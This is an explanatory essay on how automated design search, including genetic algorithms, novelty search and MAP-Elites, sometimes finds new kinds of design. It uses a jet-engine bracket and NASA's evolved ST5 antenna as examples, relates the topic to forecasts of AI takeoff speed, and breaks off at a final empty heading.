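# When automated design search finds new kinds of design, and what that implies for AI takeoff speed

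## What counts as a new kind of design

Automated design search uses computers to find designs by trial. A program proposes a candidate, tests it, keeps it if it does well, and builds the next candidate from what it has kept. Engineers have searched this way since the 1960s for antennas, circuits, load-bearing parts, chips and materials, and more recently for computer programs, mathematical constructions and methods of building AI systems. Most results are better-tuned versions of designs they already had. Occasionally the program returns a new kind of design, with a layout or a way of working that nobody had suggested to it. How often that happens depends a good deal on what counts as a new kind, which people who study invention have defined in several ways.

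### The search loop

A convenient example is the titanium lifting bracket for a jet engine. In 2013 General Electric and the website GrabCAD ran an open contest to design the lightest one. Whalen, Beyene and Mueller (2021) report in *SimJEB* that every entry had to fit inside a given space, use the same four bolt holes and one attachment point, and carry four different loads without the metal yielding. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) turns a version of the task into rules that a program can check: the stress must be at most 633 megapascals under each of the four loads, the mass must be at most 1.0 kilogram, and the bracket must fit in a box measuring 203 by 152 by 102 millimetres. A kilogram of the alloy fills about 7% of that box, so most of the problem is deciding which parts of the box to leave empty.

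To search for such a bracket, a program needs a *representation*, the encoding that turns numbers, commands or code into a design. Suppose an engineer describes the bracket as a flat base plate with an upright lug and leaves three numbers open: the thickness of the plate, the thickness of the lug, and the radius of the curve where they meet. Each choice of the three numbers defines a bracket, and the set of all such brackets is the *design space*.

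The *variation step* produces new candidates from old ones. Here it might change one of the numbers by up to half a millimetre. Other searches recombine two good designs, follow a gradient, or ask a language model to rewrite code. An *evaluator* then scores each candidate. For a bracket this is usually a finite element simulation, which divides the part into thousands of small blocks and calculates how each one deforms under load. *Selection* determines which candidates the program keeps, in this case the lightest one that stays under the stress limit, and the loop begins again.

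Suppose the first bracket weighs 1.4 kilograms. The program shaves the plate, thickens the curve a little, shaves the lug, and after several hundred rounds gets the weight down to 1.1 kilograms. Now every further cut pushes the stress over the limit, and every addition makes the part heavier. The search has reached a *local optimum*, a design that no single variation step improves, though better designs exist. The bracket is still above the one-kilogram target, and running the program longer will not help.

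Other fields divide the loop differently. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, finds three processes in any evolutionary system, biological or artificial: generating an individual from its genetic description, evaluating it, and reproducing the successful ones with variation. Taylor treats selection as part of evaluation. Allaire, Cavallina and colleagues (2019), in *The homogenization method for topology optimization of structures*, define a structural design problem by a model of how the structure behaves, an objective to minimize or maximize, and a set of admissible designs, which is the design space. They sort problems by how wide that space is. In sizing optimization, a few quantities such as thickness vary. In shape optimization, the boundary of the part can move, but no new boundary can appear. In topology optimization, holes can also open and close.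 A sizing search over the plate bracket will never return a bracket with a window cut through it, however good its evaluator, because no setting of its three numbers describes one.

### Where refinement ends

*Local refinement* improves a design through small changes that keep its structure and working principle. A *new kind of design* has a structure or working principle that tuning the earlier design's parameters could not have produced. This definition is ambiguous because the same object can be described in many ways, each with its own parameters.

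Whether the window in the bracket counts as a new kind of design depends on how the engineer describes the plate. It is new relative to the three-number description. It is also new if the engineer describes the plate by its thickness at every point and sets a minimum greater than zero, as Allaire and colleagues do for a stretched membrane in their standard sizing example, because that description can't represent a hole. If the minimum is zero, a hole is just another thickness setting. On a grid of a million cells, each full or empty, every bracket that anyone will ever make is some setting of the cells, to within the size of a cell, so no bracket would count as a new kind of design.

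A useful convention is to judge novelty against the earlier design as its engineers would have described it. Novelty cannot be judged against the search program's own encoding, because a program can only output what its encoding can express, and by that standard no search would ever find anything new. Under this convention, a program that works on a grid and returns an open frame of struts has found a new kind of bracket relative to the plate, even though its encoding could express the frame from the start.

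Taylor makes the same dependence explicit. Taylor calls a novelty exploratory if the current model of the system already describes it, expansive if the model has to change but its underlying concepts do not, and transformational if it needs a new concept. For simulated creatures in a virtual world, an unusually long limb would be exploratory, legs among creatures that had only slithered might be expansive, and flight might be transformational. Taylor also says "might", because each label holds only relative to a given model. Taylor fixes that model when the system starts. If the model grew with each discovery, the second creature to evolve flight would count as ordinary.

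People often sort designs by eye. Whalen and colleagues cleaned up and simulated 381 brackets derived from the General Electric contest, and an expert assigned each to one of six categories: block, flat, arch, butterfly, beam and other. They call both the categories and the sorting subjective. In their simulations, all six categories appeared among the brackets with the best available trade-offs between low mass and stiffness, so a design's kind should not be confused with its quality.

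### Exploring a space and transforming it

The philosopher Margaret Boden drew the best-known version of the distinction. In exploratory creativity, writes Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, a person moves around inside a "conceptual space", a style of thinking that a set of mostly unspoken rules defines. In transformational creativity the person alters or drops one of the rules, and ideas become possible that were not possible before. Boden's example is benzene. Chemists who took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms could not have arrived at its structure by trying more strings. Kekulé changed the rule from open string to closed ring, and aromatic chemistry followed. (Boden has a third type, combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.)

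Boden concedes that there is "no clear-cut distinction" between exploring and transforming, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that the old rules forbade. Someone therefore has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, try to replace that judgement with a count. They draw a field's rules as a graph in which each rule points to the rules it presupposes, and they measure a rule's "transformative potential" by how many others depend on it. They prove that the rule with the most potential is always an axiom, a rule that presupposes nothing, because whatever depends on a rule also depends on everything that rule presupposes. The proof doesn't settle who should draw the graph, but the count fits the bracket well. Both "the plate has one thickness" and "the lug meets the plate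 in a curve" presuppose "the base is a solid plate". The thickness rule can change without affecting the other rules, but if the base is no longer a solid plate, the three numbers no longer describe anything.

Some theorists reply to Boden that transformation is only exploration one level up, a search through sets of rules. Boden answers that only transformation changes any of the initial rules. Still, the theorists' reply suggests a method for building search programs. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) applies it to language models. The model first proposes a changed set of assumptions, then looks for a solution under them, while the hard requirements of the task stay fixed. For the bracket, the model would have to keep the loads and bolt holes but could drop the plate.

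How far a program strays also depends on its variation step. Boden compares two programs that breed pictures. Karl Sims's program allowed mutations that put one picture-generating program inside another, and it often produced images with no visible resemblance to their parents. Because the mutations could be so large, people who tried to steer the program towards a colour or shape they liked soon lost it again. William Latham's program allowed only small changes, such as a new value for a number, and it produced images that Latham could not have imagined but that still looked like his work.

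Engineers have a parallel distinction. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, Vincenti (1993) calls design normal when the engineer knows from the start how the device works and what its customary features are. Before the jet, designers of aircraft engines took for granted a petrol-fuelled, four-stroke piston engine, with its cylinders in a circle if it was air-cooled and in rows if it was liquid-cooled. They worked on cutting weight and fuel consumption or raising power, which could be very demanding. The inventors of the turbojet could take almost nothing for granted, and Vincenti calls their work radical design. He says that normal design makes up by far the bulk of engineering, and that the two are hard to separate at middle levels of novelty. His test does not transfer directly to a search program, because the program has no assumptions beyond those in its representation, but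 one can still compare its output with the list of customary features.

### Four tests

Four questions cover most of what these writers care about.

One test is whether tuning the old design could have produced the new one. To apply it, one lists the old design's parameters, varies them over their whole range, and checks whether the new design is among the results. This test is the strictest and the most sensitive to how one describes the old design.

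*Does it work by a different structure or principle?* In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) calls a technology radically novel if it achieves its purpose by a base principle not used for that purpose before. Radar qualifies because earlier systems detected aircraft by listening for them. The laser printer and the turbojet also qualify. Watt's steam engine does not, because it added a separate condenser to Newcomen's engine but kept the same principle. The definition above is broader than Arthur's because it also counts new structures, so it includes an open-frame bracket that resists load by the same physics as a plate.

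*How far does performance jump above the trend?* The research group AI Impacts, which has looked for such jumps in the history of technology, sets out a measure in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years that the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed:

discontinuity = (improvement over the last record ÷ earlier improvement per year) − years elapsed

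Suppose the lightest known bracket weighs 1,000 grams and the record has been falling by 20 grams a year. Three years later, someone produces a bracket that weighs 700 grams. At the old rate, the 300-gram drop would have taken 15 years. It took three, so the discontinuity is 12 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is ten years or more, large if it is a hundred or more, and robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend.

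The result depends on the earlier trend. If the record had been falling by 100 grams a year, the same 700-gram bracket would have arrived exactly on schedule. If the trend is taken as 2% a year instead of 20 grams a year, the result rises from 12 years to nearly 15. It also depends on the metric, since a bracket that is far ahead on mass may be unremarkable on cost. A field that makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once scores zero.

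One test of a new kind of design is whether later designers adopted it. In *When is an invention really radical?*, Dahlin and Behrens (2005) require a successful radical invention to be novel, be unique, and affect later technology. Using these criteria, they identified six of 581 tennis racket patents granted between 1971 and 2001. Industry experts regard two of the six, the oversized and the wide-body racket, as radical. One can check novelty and uniqueness before a product reaches the market, but impact only years afterwards, so this test is of little use for recent designs.

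The tests can easily give different answers about the same design, as these invented cases do:

| Invented case | Could tuning reach it? | New structure or principle? | Jump above trend? | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program adjusts a bracket's thickness in 2,000 places and cuts its mass by 30%, in a field that had managed 1% a year | Yes | No | Yes, over 30 years | Yes, everywhere |
| A program returns a lattice of thin struts that weighs the same as the best plate and is hard to inspect | No | Yes | No | No |
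| A program thins the spring arm of a latch until the arm buckles, so that the latch snaps between two positions where it used to bend | Yes | Yes | Slight | Yes |
| A program finds a new layout for a suspension arm, no stronger than the old one but cheaper to cast | No | Yes | On cost, not on strength | Yes |

The first two questions bear on whether a design is of a new kind, and the last two on what it was worth. A large jump on its own is therefore poor evidence of a new kind, and the lack of one is poor evidence against. The latch fits neither of the two definitions given earlier. Its working principle changed when smooth tuning carried it over a threshold, so it is not local refinement. It is not a new kind of design either, since tuning the old latch was enough to produce it. A reader who follows Arthur could fairly call it an invention.

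### Why forecasters of AI takeoff care

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters care about design search because AI research is partly a search for better AI designs, and AI systems increasingly carry out that search themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think this could compress years of advances into months or less. If such a search sometimes finds new kinds of AI design, progress might come in jumps, but a takeoff can be fast without them. Speed is a matter of calendar time, and definitions of it vary widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports, calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano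 calls it slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which would still be extremely rapid growth. Progress is smooth if ability never leaps ahead of its trend. For example, a thousand successive improvements of 0.23% multiply performance by about ten, and if they all arrive within a month, progress is very fast without any large step. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, allows for a takeoff that lasts under a year and has no discontinuity. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its safety planning on the assumption that there will be no large jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort, but makes no such assumption about calendar time. If progress is smooth, developers can test their precautions on weaker systems first, but if it is also fast, they have little time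 to act on the results.

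## How genetic algorithms search, and why they stall

A search program can find a new kind of design only if it moves away from the design it has been tuning. The best-known attempt at such a program is the genetic algorithm, which the computer scientist John Holland developed in the mid-1960s. It keeps a population of candidates, where a simple search keeps one, and combines pieces of old candidates to make new ones. As Holland recounts in *Genetic Algorithms*, earlier programs that imitated evolution relied on mutation alone and did poorly. Hans Bremermann at Berkeley then added a kind of mating that summed the corresponding genes of two parents, which works only for characteristics that can sensibly be added. Holland's programs swapped sections of the parents' descriptions, so they could combine any candidates that can be written as strings of symbols.

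### Breeding strings of bits

The user first has to encode the design. Take the bracket with three adjustable dimensions. Six bits for each dimension allow 64 values, so a string of 18 bits describes one of 262,144 brackets. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Fill a population of, say, 250 with random strings.
2. Decode each string into a design and score it with the evaluator. The score is the string's *fitness*.
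3. Choose parents at random, with the odds in favour of higher-scoring strings.
4. Line up two parents, cut both at the same random point, and swap the tails to make two children. This is *recombination*, or crossover.
5. Flip each bit of the children with a small probability. This is *mutation*.
6. Put the children in place of low-scoring strings, so that the population stays the same size.
7. Go back to step 2. Stop when a design meets the target, when the budget of evaluations runs out, or when the best score has not improved for a long time.

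A genetic algorithm only needs the evaluator to return a score for each design. The gradient methods common in topology optimization also use information about how the score responds to each small change in the design.

Holland relied mainly on recombination. In his version, mutation flips only about one symbol in 10,000, in case the population becomes uniform. Recombination is meant to spread good groups of bits, or building blocks, through the population and bring them together in one string. But a cut can also break a good group apart. In a string of six bits, only one of the five possible cuts separates the first two bits, while every cut separates the first from the last. It therefore helps to put dimensions that must match, such as the thickness of the lug and the radius of its curve, side by side in the string.

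Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest applied the method to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting in any single round, but two players who both defect score less than two who both cooperate. Axelrod and Forrest encoded a strategy as 64 bits, one reply for each possible history of the last three rounds, which allows about 18 quintillion strategies. Holland reports that the program began with a small random set of poor strategies and soon arrived at tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Later it produced a strategy that exploited opponents who could be bluffed into cooperating after a defection and played tit for tat against everyone else. The 64-bit encoding allowed both strategies from the start, but nobody had put either into the population.

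### Fitness landscapes and deception

Holland pictures the set of all strings as a landscape in which a string's height is its score. The variation step determines which strings are neighbours, so changing the step changes the landscape. A local optimum is one of the lower peaks. It has a *basin of attraction*, the region from which climbing leads to that peak. Hagg (2021), in *Discovering the preference hypervolume*, describes the basin as a region that a search can leave only through low-scoring designs.

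A score can lead a search away from the best design. For example, a score for strings of ten bits might count the ones, except that the string of ten zeros scores 12. The best string is then all zeros, and the runner-up, all ones, scores 10. A random string has about five ones. Flipping one of its zeros raises the score and flipping one of its ones lowers it, so a program that accepts only improvements adds ones until it has ten. If the program always makes the flip that raises the score most, it reaches all zeros only when it starts there or at one of the ten strings with a single one, which together make up 11 of the 1,024 possible starting points.

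Averages over many strings are just as misleading. Strings that begin with a 1 score 5.5 on average, compared with about 4.5 for those that begin with a 0. Even strings that begin with nine zeros average only 6.5, while those that begin with nine ones average 9.5.

Once the program is at all ones, any single flip lowers the score to 9. It could still jump straight to all zeros if mutation flipped all ten bits at once. At a mutation rate of 0.1 per bit, the probability of that is 0.1^10, or 10^-10. A blind guess has a chance of 1 in 1,024. After all its climbing, the program is almost ten million times less likely to hit the best string on its next try than a program that picks strings at random. (Ten bits is a toy size, and a starting population of 250 random strings would contain all zeros about one time in five. With 100 bits there are about 10^30 strings, and guessing would fail too.)

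Researchers call such problems *deceptive*. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define a deceptive problem as one where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time by following the score. Their everyday example is the woven finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them and you have to push them together first. They expect deception to get worse as goals become more ambitious, because it becomes harder to write a score that rewards the *stepping stones*, the intermediate designs on the way to the goal.

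Selection limits the benefit of keeping a population, because it makes the members alike. If copies of a good string double every generation, they can fill a population of 250 in eight generations. Once every string has a 1 in the third position, recombination cannot produce a 0 there. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes an earlier project, in which Clune took part, that evolved simulated soft-bodied robots. The project produced many kinds of body across separate runs, but within each run the program settled on one kind and spent most of its time on variations of it.

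### Ways across the gap

Some mutations, called *neutral*, leave the score unchanged. Suppose a computer program contains a line whose result nothing uses. Mutation can rewrite that line repeatedly without affecting the score, until one more change connects it to the output. By drifting among equally good designs, a population can come within one step of designs that were out of reach from where it began. But Lehman and Stanley point out that the score cannot guide the search among equally good designs, so if the way out requires a particular series of mutations, the search may wander for a long time. In the ten-bit problem, the drift cannot begin, because all ones is the only string that scores 10.

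Recombination can cover a long distance in one move. If the program cuts 1111100000 and 0000011111 in the middle and swaps the tails, one child is all ones and the other is all zeros. But both parents score only 5, and selection tends to remove such strings within a few generations. Recombination is more dependable when the parts are useful on their own. If one bracket has a good plate and another has a good lug, selection keeps both brackets long enough for the program to combine them.

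The program could also take larger steps. At a mutation rate of 0.5, the jump from all ones to all zeros is as likely as any other, but every child is then a random guess that keeps nothing of its parent, so the program can no longer improve a design gradually. Karl Sims's picture-breeding program had a milder form of this problem. Simulated annealing, an older method, keeps the steps small and sometimes accepts a worse design. To get from all ones to all zeros by single flips, it would have to accept a worse design nine times in a row before the tenth flip produced a better one.

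A richer representation can remove the gap. For example, we could add an eleventh bit that, when it is 1, inverts the other ten as the program decodes them. All ones and all zeros would then be a single flip apart, and at a mutation rate of 0.1 a child would make exactly that move about once in 29 tries. This makes the move more than 300 million times as likely as before, with the same evaluator and the same best design. Hagg calls an encoding *sensitive* where a small change in the string makes a large change in the design. For example, moving one control point of a curve from 0.99 to 1.01 might visibly change its shape. An encoding that is sensitive everywhere has the same drawback as a high mutation rate. The eleventh bit makes one large change available and leaves the others small, but it helps only because whoever added it guessed that inversion would matter in this problem.

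### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, showed in what sense a search cannot do without such guesses. They consider a finite set of designs and a finite set of possible scores. A problem, *f*, is any assignment of scores to designs. A search algorithm is any rule that picks the next untested design on the basis of the results so far. Their main theorem covers any two algorithms, A and B, and any sequence of scores from the first *m* tests:

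Σ P(scores | *f*, *m*, A) = Σ P(scores | *f*, *m*, B), with both sums taken over every possible problem *f*

For example, if there are three designs and each scores either 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. An algorithm that tests two of the designs fails to find a 1 only if both score 0, which happens in two of the eight problems. This is true whichever two it tests, even if it chooses the second after seeing the first one's score. Every such algorithm therefore finds a 1 in six of the eight problems.

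Most possible problems are noise. Ten-bit strings with scores from 0 to 12 allow 13^1,024 problems, a number with more than 1,100 digits, and in nearly all of them a string's score has nothing to do with its neighbours' scores. Past results then carry no information about untested designs, so no way of using them can help. Averaged over all possible problems, hill climbing is no better at finding high scores than walking downhill, and any algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on the rest.

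These theorems don't prove that genetic algorithms are useless for designing brackets, because engineers work on a tiny and unusual fraction of the possible problems, in which similar designs tend to perform similarly. Wolpert and Macready agree that no practitioner faces all problems equally often, but they warn that the mere existence of structure in a problem is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. Somebody has to know what the structure is and build it into the search. The theorems also count only how many different designs an algorithm tests, not its computing time. And because they concern averages over every possible problem, they do not rule out a single method that does well on all the problems people care about.

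### Selecting for difference

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley left the variation step alone and changed what the program rewards. Their method, novelty search, ignores progress towards the goal and favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. The user decides how to describe a behaviour and how to measure the distance between two of them. A candidate's novelty is its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours, *n*₁ to *n*ₖ, among the current population and an archive of past candidates:

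novelty(*x*) = [dist(*x*, *n*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *n*ₖ)] ÷ *k*

The most novel candidates become parents, and any candidate above a novelty threshold enters the archive. The program uses the goal only as a stopping condition.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacles, four more register the direction of the goal, and a neural network turns the readings into steering and speed. Every version of the experiment searched for a network that could drive the robot to the goal, using the same evolutionary algorithm, which starts with very small networks and gradually adds to them. One version rewarded the robot for ending its run close to the goal, another rewarded it for ending far from where other robots had ended, and a third assigned scores at random. The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, so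 a robot has to pass through places that score badly for closeness before it can get there.

| Maze | Rewarded for novelty | Rewarded for closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

(A later passage of the paper gives four successes for selecting for closeness on the hard maze.) On that maze, selecting for closeness worked no better than assigning random scores. Novelty search took about 35,000 evaluations on average when it succeeded. It also did better on a harder task, making a two-legged robot walk. Over 50 runs of each method, its robots covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 simulated seconds, against 2.88 for robots selected for distance. Its best robot covered 13.7 metres, against 6.8 for the best robot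 selected for distance.

Novelty search depends heavily on how the user describes behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its final distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Under that description, a robot in a dead end counts as the same as one on the right path if both are equally far from the goal.

Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by picking the ones they like, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Visitors can also start from pictures that others have published. Lehman and Stanley (2011) report in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that visitors have arrived at recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, usually from ancestors that looked nothing like them. Visitors who set out to breed a particular kind of image often fail. When researchers set finished Picbreeder images as targets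 for the same algorithm and encoding, it could not effectively evolve them again. These results show how little a stepping stone can resemble what it leads to, although Picbreeder is not a pure case of search without a score, since human taste does the selecting.

### When the space is very large

The maze with two walls removed illustrates the main objection to selecting for novelty. A robot there can always end up somewhere new by driving across the empty ground at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about mazes. Cuccu and Gomez (2011) argue in *When Novelty Is Not Enough* that earlier studies had used only problems with a limited number of different solutions. They tested a task with a much larger solution space and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. Gomes (2013), who worked on robot swarms, likewise warns that much of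 the effort can go into behaviours that are new but useless.

In the ten-bit problem, how the search can reach all zeros depends on how behaviour is defined. If the behaviour is the number of ones, there are only eleven behaviours, and rewarding rare behaviours pushes the population towards both ends of the range, one of which is all zeros. If the behaviour is the whole string, there are 1,024 behaviours, and the search comes close to listing them all. With 100 bits, counting ones still gives only 101 behaviours, but there are far too many strings to list.

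Lehman and Stanley reply that a large space of behaviours need not defeat novelty search. In one test they recorded the robot's position 200 times during a run instead of once at the end, so that 400 numbers described each behaviour. Novelty search still solved the hard maze with no significant loss of performance. They suggest this is because the program starts with small networks and so tries simple behaviours before chaotic ones. They add that the search for the goal did no better on the opened maze, so novelty search's failure there is no reason to go back to the score. Their reply holds for robots, because walls and physics restrict what a robot can do. It is weaker for a task such as classifying patterns, which Lehman and Stanley concede has no such restrictions and might need artificial ones.

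A common remedy is to reward both novelty and performance, as *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) does for teams of robots. According to *AI-GAs* (2019), this works but still tends to produce one or a few variations on a single theme. One reason is that all candidates usually compete on the same score. Mouret and Clune cite Lehman and Stanley's comparison of this to racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers and hoping to get the fastest of each.

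### A map of the best designs

MAP-Elites, the method that Mouret and Clune propose, lets a design compete only with designs of its own type. For the bracket, the score might be low mass at an acceptable stress, and the types might depend on height and on the number of holes. The procedure is short:

1. Choose the score and the features of interest, and divide each feature into bands. The bands form a grid of cells.
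2. Generate some random designs, then score them and measure their features. Put each in its cell, keeping only the best if several belong in the same one.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its design by mutation, recombination or both.
4. Score the copy, measure its features and find its cell.
5. If the cell is empty or holds a worse design, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
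6. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out, and return the whole grid.

In the ten-bit problem, with the number of ones as the feature, a string with a single one scores only 1. The search keeps it anyway, because no other string in its cell can score higher. At a mutation rate of 0.1, about one in 26 of its children is all zeros.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that take eight pixels as input and detect whether there is a pattern of interest on both the left and the right. The grid had 512 by 512 cells, arranged by the cost of a network's connections and by how far the network divides into separate modules. They gave each method 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and also found better individual networks, even though the ordinary algorithm selected only for performance. Mouret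 and Clune call the experiments preliminary. Most of the winning networks had a parent in a nearby part of the grid, but the full ancestries of four winners picked at random passed through many regions. Networks of one type had led to networks of another, so a search confined to one region might have missed the winners.

Later systems use the idea too, including AlphaEvolve, in which language models rewrite programs. But the grid grows quickly with the number of features (six features with ten bands each make a million cells), and a person usually chooses the features. If brackets are mapped by height and number of holes, for example, a frame of struts and a plate with the same height and number of holes share a cell. If the first frame the program finds is slightly heavier than the plate, the program discards it in step 5.

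## Evolved antennas

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. Each carried an antenna designed by a genetic algorithm, a wire bent at odd angles and small enough to fit in a one-inch box. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who ran the search, call the antenna the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The case is useful for distinguishing what a search program contributes from what its users do, because a contractor designed an antenna for the same satellites by hand.

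### Crooked wires

Engineers usually start designing a wire antenna from a shape they know. They simulate the currents in it, then adjust its dimensions using intuition, experience and simplified equations (Altshuler and Linden 1997, *Wire-antenna designs using genetic algorithms*). They also tend to keep the shape simple, and often symmetrical, so they can analyse it. *Wiring like mother nature* (Linden and Altshuler 1999) remarks that nearly all such designs "make sense" to someone looking at them, and that designs from a genetic algorithm don't have to.

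Their own designs from the 1990s included the crooked-wire antenna, a chain of straight wires joined end to end. The algorithm chose the position and length of each wire. One goal was to cover the whole sky with circularly polarized waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel. The antennas did this with less than 4 decibels of variation between directions, and their shapes were ones an engineer would be unlikely to draw. The two patented the method as *Process for the design of antennas using genetic algorithms*, and Linden went on to work on the NASA antenna.

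### What the mission required

The satellites were to fly about 35,000 kilometres above the Earth and communicate with a 34-metre dish on the ground. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list the main requirements:

- The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 megahertz and receive at about 7,209.
- Its voltage standing wave ratio, which measures how much of the signal bounces back at the junction between cable and antenna, had to be below 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving. A perfect match has a ratio of 1. At 1.2 just under 1% of the power bounces back, and at 1.5 the figure is 4%.
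- Its gain had to be at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis. That is the strength of an imaginary antenna that sends circularly polarized waves equally in all directions.
- It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 centimetres high and wide.

A circularly polarized antenna with a wide beam is hard to design even for one frequency, and this one had to work at two widely separated frequencies.

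### Two encodings and two scores

Before any search began, the team decided from experience that the antenna would be a monopole, a wire antenna that stands on a metal surface and takes its signal at the base. It would have four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next. The algorithm designed one arm, and the program copied it three times.

The team wrote two genetic algorithms. The first represented an arm as four straight segments, with three coordinates for the end of each, so 12 real numbers defined an antenna. The second represented an arm as a small program, in the style of the drawing language Logo. The command *forward* adds a wire of a given length and radius, and three *rotate* commands turn the direction of travel about the x, y or z axis. The commands form a tree, and the arm forks wherever a *forward* command has two commands below it.

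The algorithms also differed in other ways:

| | Branching arms | Unbranched arms |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | tree of commands | 12 real numbers |
| Population | 200 | 50, half of them kept each generation |
| Mutation rate | 50% | 1% |
| Score depends on | reflected signal and gain | gain only |
| Target gain | 0.5 dBic, from 40 to 90 degrees | 3 dBic, from 40 to 80 degrees |

For branching arms, the program calculated three quantities, multiplied them, and looked for the lowest result:

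*F* = reflection × shortfall × misses

*Reflection* is the product of the two standing wave ratios, after some adjustment. If the transmitting ratio is above 1.15, or the receiving ratio above 1.25, the program adds twice the excess as a penalty. It counts anything below 1.1 as 1.1, so reducing a ratio further doesn't improve the score. For the other two quantities, the program samples the gain every five degrees, in about 800 directions. *Shortfall* is 1 plus a tenth of the total decibels by which the gain in those directions falls below the target. *Misses* is 1 plus a tenth of the number of directions in which the gain is below about zero.

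The best possible score is 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. An antenna that exactly meets both reflection limits and has enough gain in every direction scores 1.3 × 2.0 = 2.6. If ten of its 800 directions drop to -0.5 dBic, *shortfall* and *misses* both double, and the score rises to 10.4. The score therefore favors designs with reflection well below the limits and heavily penalizes even a few weak directions.

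Because a real antenna never quite matches its drawing, the program scored each branching design several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and used the worst score. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies. For unbranched arms, the score was simply the squared shortfall in gain below 3 dBic, summed over the required directions at both frequencies.

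Both algorithms used the same evaluator, a standard simulator called the Numerical Electromagnetics Code. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which made it slow to simulate, so during the search the team replaced it with an infinite flat sheet of metal. They then checked promising designs on a sheet the size and shape of the satellite's top. SpaceRef's *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna* reports that the initial design took about 10 hours on 80 personal computers, and quotes the project's leader, Jason Lohn, as saying that the software examined millions of designs. That total must cover many runs, because one run of the unbranched algorithm stopped after at most 100 generations and could test only about 2,500 designs.

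### The antennas and the contractor's helix

Lohn and colleagues built the best antenna from each algorithm. The branching antenna, ST5-3-10, met the gain requirements in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Its measured standing wave ratios were slightly too high, which they blamed on a mismatch in the test equipment and expected to fix. Its arm had only one fork, but the tree that described it was large, with up to a dozen rotations in a row when two would have been enough. Redundant commands like these leave room for neutral mutations.

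Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the work for a 2004 award for machine results that compete with human ones. They wrote that the two antennas performed very similarly. The similar performance doesn't show that branching was worthless, because the two algorithms had different scores, targets, populations and mutation rates. The team also made no statistical comparison across runs, since their aim was to deliver an antenna.

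The comparison with the human design has a similar weakness. The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, which had won the contract for the antennas, designed a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound around a common axis. According to the award entry, this antenna did not meet the mission requirements and the evolved one did. This is true, but the mission had also issued a second, "desired" specification with more gain close to the horizon: 2 dBic at 80 degrees from the axis and 4 dBic at 90. The mission's managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to the second specification than to the first, and the contractor designed for that and did well on it. The branching algorithm did well on the first specification, but it was not set the desired values as a target.

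Linden and colleagues report efficiencies measured on a mock-up of the satellite, which has one antenna on top and one underneath. Efficiency was 38% with two helices, 80% with a helix and an evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. They attribute the evolved antenna's lower power needs to its high gain over a wider range of angles, and their score rewarded that breadth. According to the encyclopedia entry *Space Technology 5*, each satellite flew with one antenna of each type, the combination that measured 80%.

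The evolved antenna also needed no phasing circuit, the component that coordinates the signals in the helix's four wires. This removed a manufacturing step, although the bent wires were somewhat awkward to make without automatic wire-forming machines.

The team estimated that the evolved antenna took three person-months to design and prototype and the helix five. The estimate leaves out the software, on which SpaceRef says four NASA computer scientists spent two years. If they worked on it full time, that is 96 person-months, and at a saving of two per antenna the program would have to design 48 antennas to pay for itself. (NASA did intend it for other devices as well, including tiny gyroscopes.)

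### A new orbit

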